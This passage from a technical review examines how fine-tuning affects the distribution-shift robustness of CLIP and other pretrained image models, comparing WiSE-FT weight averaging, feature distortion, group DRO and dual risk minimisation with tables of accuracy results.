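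Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch is a fair measure of how well CLIP handles sketches, but a poor guide to how it will handle domains that the web covers thinly, and users often can't tell in advance which domains those are. Mayilvahanan and colleagues report that a small OpenCLIP model had a zero-shot accuracy of only 7.5% on wildlife-camera photographs and 13.0% on satellite images. Both tasks are also hard because they have many similar classes, but such low accuracy would have been hard to predict from the results on sketches.

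Exposure also affects how to interpret a comparison between CLIP and robust training. At the strict threshold, ImageNet contains about 5,000 renditions, and LAION-200M contains 16 million. Training with DRO on ImageNet could give those 5,000 images more weight but couldn't add new ones. Even on LAION-200M, DRO might gain little from changing the proportions. In the 57-million-image experiments, raising the share of renditions from roughly 8–14% in the random sample to 23% added about 1 point of accuracy on renditions, while removing them all lowered it by 22 points.

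## What happens to the gain during fine-tuning?

Zero-shot CLIP is good at naming everyday objects but poor at tasks such as identifying animals in wildlife-camera photographs, so users of such models usually fine-tune them on their own data. Fine-tuning raises ID accuracy, but it can undo part of the gain from pretraining. When Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, its ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.6% to 86.2%, but its average accuracy on five shifted test sets fell from 73.4% to 68.6%.

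### A rise and then a fall

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2022), Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues trained image networks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, some from pretrained weights and some from random ones, and measured ID and OOD accuracy after every pass through the data. The pretrained networks' effective robustness started near zero, rose to a peak partway through training and then declined. Networks that started from random weights never had significant effective robustness.

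Accuracy kept rising on both in-distribution and shifted data while effective robustness declined, as the networks moved back toward the line that predicts one accuracy from the other. By the end of training, their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had vanished. Some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, and Andreassen and colleagues don't know why these two datasets differ from ImageNetV2.

Part of the peak comes from how effective robustness is measured. A model whose accuracy didn't drop under the shift would have an effective robustness of x − β(x), where x is its ID accuracy. With the line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for CIFAR-10.1, this gap is 14 points at an ID accuracy of 70%, 7 at 95% and 4 at 98%. A network that always closed half of this gap would therefore appear to lose robustness as its ID accuracy rose. But this can't explain the fall to zero on ImageNetV2, because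 a model with 80% ImageNet accuracy would still have an effective robustness of 11 points if its accuracy didn't drop.

Stopping fine-tuning when effective robustness peaks isn't a practical remedy, because accuracy is still low at that point. When Andreassen and colleagues ranked their models by ImageNet accuracy, the largest network at its peak came just below AlexNet, which has an accuracy of 56.5%.

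The height of the peak depended on the pretraining data. For networks pretrained on random subsets of JFT, Google's private collection of 300 million images, the peak rose as the subsets grew from 1.28 million to 32 million images. It then levelled off, perhaps because all the networks were pretrained for the same number of steps. More varied collections mostly gave higher peaks too. Adding a round of ImageNet training between pretraining on a larger collection and fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 lowered the peak by about 1 point.

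Fine-tuning on harder examples also raised effective robustness. Networks trained on only the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images had more effective robustness than those trained on 5,000 random or easy ones, but they ended with lower ID accuracy than those trained on random images. Andreassen and colleagues tried several schedules that changed the difficulty of the examples during training, and none gave both high ID accuracy and high effective robustness.

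The effectively robust networks also got different images right. Every ordinary model in the comparison misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test images. The best pretrained network got 10% of these right, or 237 images from 198 classes, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8%. The researchers looked through all 237 and found no pattern.

This fits Mania and Sra's explanation of the linear trend, which assumes that better models get right most of the examples that weaker models get right. When the pretrained network's gain peaked, it violated that condition, while their other condition, on the size of the distribution shift, still held. By the end of fine-tuning, its predictions overlapped with ordinary models' predictions about as much as ordinary models' predictions overlapped with each other.

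Reducing how much a model forgot during fine-tuning did not help preserve the gain in experiments by Andreassen and colleagues. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39% accuracy on ImageNet while it learned CIFAR-10. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept its ImageNet accuracy at 63%, but the model had no more effective robustness than it did without them. A penalty for moving the output layer away from its pretrained weights didn't help either.

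### Distorted features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) propose a mechanism in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. Fine-tuning usually begins by putting a new output layer with random weights on top of the pretrained network. Training then changes this layer and the features beneath it together, so the features adjust to an output layer that is still wrong.

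For example, suppose the correct output is y = x₁ + x₂, and the model predicts v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where v is the output layer and b₁ and b₂ define a single feature. The pretrained feature is perfect, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, but x₂ is zero in all the fine-tuning data.

If training changes only v, it reaches v = 1 and the model is right on every input. If v starts at 0 and training changes all the parameters in very small steps, v and b₁ grow together until their product is 1, at v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. b₂ doesn't change, because x₂ is always zero in the fine-tuning data. The model fits that data perfectly, but it predicts x₁ + 0.79x₂ instead of x₁ + x₂. Stopping early would make the predictions worse, because v would be even further below 1, the correct value for inputs with a non-zero x₂.

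Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks. If the pretrained features are perfect and the OOD data vary in directions that the training data lack, training only the output layer gives zero OOD error. Full fine-tuning from a random output layer has a positive OOD error throughout training.

Their remedy is to train the output layer alone first and then fine-tune the whole network from there. In the example, v would already be 1, so the second stage would change nothing. They tested this on ten shifts:

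| Method | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Output layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Output layer first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Even when Kumar and colleagues used OOD test labels to choose when to stop training, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training the output layer alone. The direct evidence of distortion is weaker. In one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The OOD features changed less, as the theory predicts, but only by about a ninth.

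Distortion also can't be the whole explanation. Andreassen and colleagues found that effective robustness rises and vanishes in much the same way when training changes only the last layer, which leaves the features intact. Separating near shifts from far ones makes the two results easier to reconcile. The last-layer tests used CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which closely imitate the original test sets, and on these two shifts Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning beat training the last layer alone. Full fine-tuning lost by large margins on more distant shifts, such as ImageNet-R, where it scored 52.4%, compared with 70.6% for training the last layer alone. On near shifts, models may return to the line mainly because they learn patterns peculiar to the ID data, which raise ID accuracy more than OOD accuracy.

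*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) found the opposite ranking when comparing seven fine-tuning strategies across six training domains, including photographs, infographics and doodles. Training only the output layer gave the lowest OOD robustness, at 61%, and full fine-tuning the highest, at 73%. This result is compatible with Kumar and colleagues' account, since they expect full fine-tuning to do better when the pretrained features are poor, but it shows that freezing the features is not always safer.

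### Averaging the weights

Wortsman and colleagues' method, WiSE-FT, takes only a few lines of code. Let θ₀ be the weights of the zero-shot model and θ₁ the weights after fine-tuning. The final model uses

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

where α is between 0 and 1. It is one network of the usual size, so it costs nothing extra to run. The table shows results for the large CLIP model. The values of ρ come from applying Andreassen and colleagues' line for ImageNetV2 to Wortsman and colleagues' accuracies.

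| CLIP model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ρ on ImageNetV2 | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 70.5% | +5.8 | 73.4% |
| Output layer trained | 85.2% | 75.8% | +0.3 | 72.6% |
| Fully fine-tuned | 86.2% | 76.8% | −0.1 | 68.6% |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 79.5% | +1.8 | 76.9% |

After either kind of fine-tuning, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNetV2 is what its in-distribution accuracy predicts. WiSE-FT recovers less than a third of the original effective robustness, but its accuracy on ImageNetV2 is 9 points higher than the zero-shot model's, which matters more to someone who wants correct answers.

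On a plot of ID against average OOD accuracy, changing α from 0 to 1 traces a path from the zero-shot model to the fine-tuned one. Picking one of the two models at random for each image would give a straight line between them, with its midpoint at 81.4% ID and 71.0% OOD accuracy. The actual path curves above and to the right of this line. At α = 0.5, it is more than 5 points better than the midpoint on both measures, and it also beats both original models on each.

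Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks normally produces a useless one. It apparently works here because fine-tuning starts from θ₀ and doesn't move far, so the networks in between remain accurate, but Wortsman and colleagues have no theory that predicts the shape of the path. The case where only the output layer changes is clearer, because averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' outputs. The zero-shot model is more confident on most of the shifted images and the fine-tuned model is more confident on ordinary ImageNet images, so the averaged output tends to follow whichever model is better on that kind of image.

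The method also removes the need to choose a learning rate for robustness, which users can't do well with only ID data. Wortsman and colleagues found that changing the learning rate could change accuracy under the shifts by as much as 8 points while changing ImageNet accuracy by only 0.3. They recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift, and this setting performed close to the best α across their experiments. With it, WiSE-FT beat ordinary fine-tuning by 3.5 points on satellite images, 6.2 on wildlife photographs and 23.2 on one of the video collections, and lost at most 0.3 points of ID performance.

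WiSE-FT needs a pretrained model that can already make predictions for the task, because θ₀ must include an output layer. With CLIP, this layer is built from the class names. For a network pretrained on JFT, Wortsman and colleagues had to match the JFT classes to the task's classes by hand.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) extends the idea to language models, combining the varied answers of early fine-tuning checkpoints with the higher single-attempt accuracy of later ones. It mainly shows a gain in the variety of answers to mathematics problems, and is less a test of distribution shift.

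### What does best now

Most newer methods still use Wortsman and colleagues' set-up, fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet and testing it on the same shifted sets. *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (September 2026) has the strongest recent result. It reports 83.3% accuracy on ImageNet, the highest in its comparison, and OOD accuracy 0.9 points above the previous best method. Its method also keeps improving with longer training, while several competing methods get worse.

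WiSE-FT remains hard to beat by much. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) compares several earlier methods on a smaller CLIP model:

| Method | ImageNet | Average of ImageNetV2, Sketch and R | Average of two sets of difficult photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.4% | 62.6% | 52.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 60.4% | 39.4% |
| FLYP | 82.6% | 64.7% | 50.9% |
| TPGM | 82.9% | 65.5% | 50.9% |
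| WiSE-FT | 82.5% | 66.6% | 50.0% |

FLYP, from 2023, fine-tunes CLIP with the same contrastive loss used in pretraining. WiSE-FT, from 2021, still outperforms both FLYP and TPGM on the first group of shifts. On the difficult photographs, which include ImageNet-A, none of the fine-tuned models matches the zero-shot model. *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (2024) reports that its adapter method, which trains far fewer parameters, has 2 points higher OOD accuracy than WiSE-FT on the large CLIP model.

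*Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures zero-shot performance on other tasks as well as ID and OOD accuracy, and tries to protect all three by preserving the geometry of CLIP's embeddings.

These benchmarks are biased towards methods that stay close to the pretrained model. Much of CLIP's accuracy on sketches and renditions comes from the drawings in its pretraining data, so a method can score well just by preserving what CLIP learned from them.

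A large pretraining set doesn't guarantee that any of the robustness gain survives fine-tuning. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) reports that one of OpenAI's CLIP models fell from between 28% and 67% on its various measures to below 9% on all of them. The training settings are the likely cause, since Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned an OpenAI model without a similar drop. The study also found that fine-tuning on smaller subsets of ImageNet lowered both ID and OOD accuracy.

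### Fine-tuning with a robust objective

DRO is at a disadvantage during fine-tuning. WiSE-FT recovers information from pretraining, but DRO only reweights the fine-tuning data, and reweighting photographs won't restore what the model learned about sketches. DRO could still help when the fine-tuning data contain the relevant variation, as in Waterbirds, where Sagawa and colleagues also started from pretrained networks.

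*Who Needs Labels?* (Gardès, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tests ways of adapting DINOv3, an image network that Meta pretrained without labels, to scientific images. It compares group DRO with ordinary fine-tuning and with a small classifier trained on top of the frozen network. The paper's own method, FINO, adapts the network using metadata, such as the region or time of day, without task labels, and then trains a small classifier.

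| Method | Wildlife, new cameras (F1) | Satellite images, worst region (accuracy) | Protein images (F1) | Chest X-rays (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 43.4 | 40.5 | 52.6 | 80.7 |
| Group DRO | 26.1 | 46.4 | 52.6 | 80.0 |
| Frozen network | 51.4 | 45.0 | 42.2 | 75.9 |
| FINO | 52.9 | 53.3 | 61.2 | 81.7 |

Group DRO gains 6 points on the satellite images, measured by worst-group accuracy, which it is meant to improve. But the frozen network comes within 1.4 points of group DRO without a robust objective. On the wildlife photographs, group DRO scores 17 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning. This could be the problem Słowik and Bottou warned of, in which a few cameras with hopeless pictures dominate training, but Gardès and colleagues don't test this. The comparison has no matching in-distribution scores, so effective robustness can't be calculated from it.

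Results for language models are similarly mixed. *STaR-DRO* (2026) fine-tunes four Llama models to label text and finds that standard group DRO improves the largest model (70 billion parameters) but makes the three smaller ones worse, lowering F1 by an average of 1.9 points on the main labels and 1.6 on the finer ones. The paper attributes this to noisy group weights, which its own variant smooths over time.

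The most favourable evidence comes from Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Risk Minimization*. Ideally they would minimise the average training loss while keeping the loss in the worst possible domain below a limit. Nobody can compute the worst case over all possible domains, so they replace it with a proxy:

minimise over θ: (ordinary loss) + λ · (loss against "core feature" labels)

To get the second set of labels, they ask GPT-4 to describe what each class looks like, without its surroundings. The original CLIP model then scores how well each training image matches the descriptions, and these scores become soft labels. The reasoning is that a model which relies only on the object itself can't fail badly when the background changes. With λ = 0 the method is exactly FLYP, which makes for a clean comparison, and Li and colleagues also combined both with WiSE-FT. Each cell gives the ID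 score, then the OOD score:

| Method | ImageNet | Wildlife cameras (F1) | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLYP | 82.6 → 60.2 | 52.2 → 35.6 | 68.6 → 41.3 |
| FLYP with WiSE-FT | 82.9 → 63.2 | 52.5 → 37.1 | 68.9 → 42.0 |
| Dual risk | 82.0 → 63.2 | 54.1 → 40.0 | 68.7 → 45.9 |
| Dual risk with WiSE-FT | 82.4 → 64.0 | 55.3 → 41.4 | 68.7 → 46.1 |

On ImageNet, the extra loss and weight averaging each add 3 points of OOD accuracy. On the satellite images and wildlife photographs, the extra loss adds over 4 points and averaging adds at most 1.5. The satellite result is the clearest evidence of effective robustness, because ID accuracy is practically the same in all four rows and so can't explain the gain. On the wildlife photographs, higher ID accuracy may explain part of the gain.

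This is hard to credit to DRO, because the proxy contains no maximum over distributions. It trains the model to match the original CLIP's output for each image. Li and colleagues point out that this limits how far the model's predictions drift from the pretrained ones. The proxy resembles WiSE-FT in that respect, but it also adds outside knowledge from GPT-4.

Some of the benefit comes from combining predictions rather than from training. The final model averages two predictions, one based on the class names and one on the descriptions. In a test with a larger CLIP model on the wildlife photographs, the OOD score rose from 41.9 to 45.1 when the trained model used only class names, and to 49.2 when it used both.

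*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) includes both WiSE-FT and group DRO in a comparison of CLIP models, but it uses Waterbirds, CelebA and a third dataset of known groups, and ranks the methods by worst-group accuracy. None of these studies fine-tunes the same pretrained model once with group DRO and once with weight averaging, then reports both ID and OOD accuracy on a natural shift.
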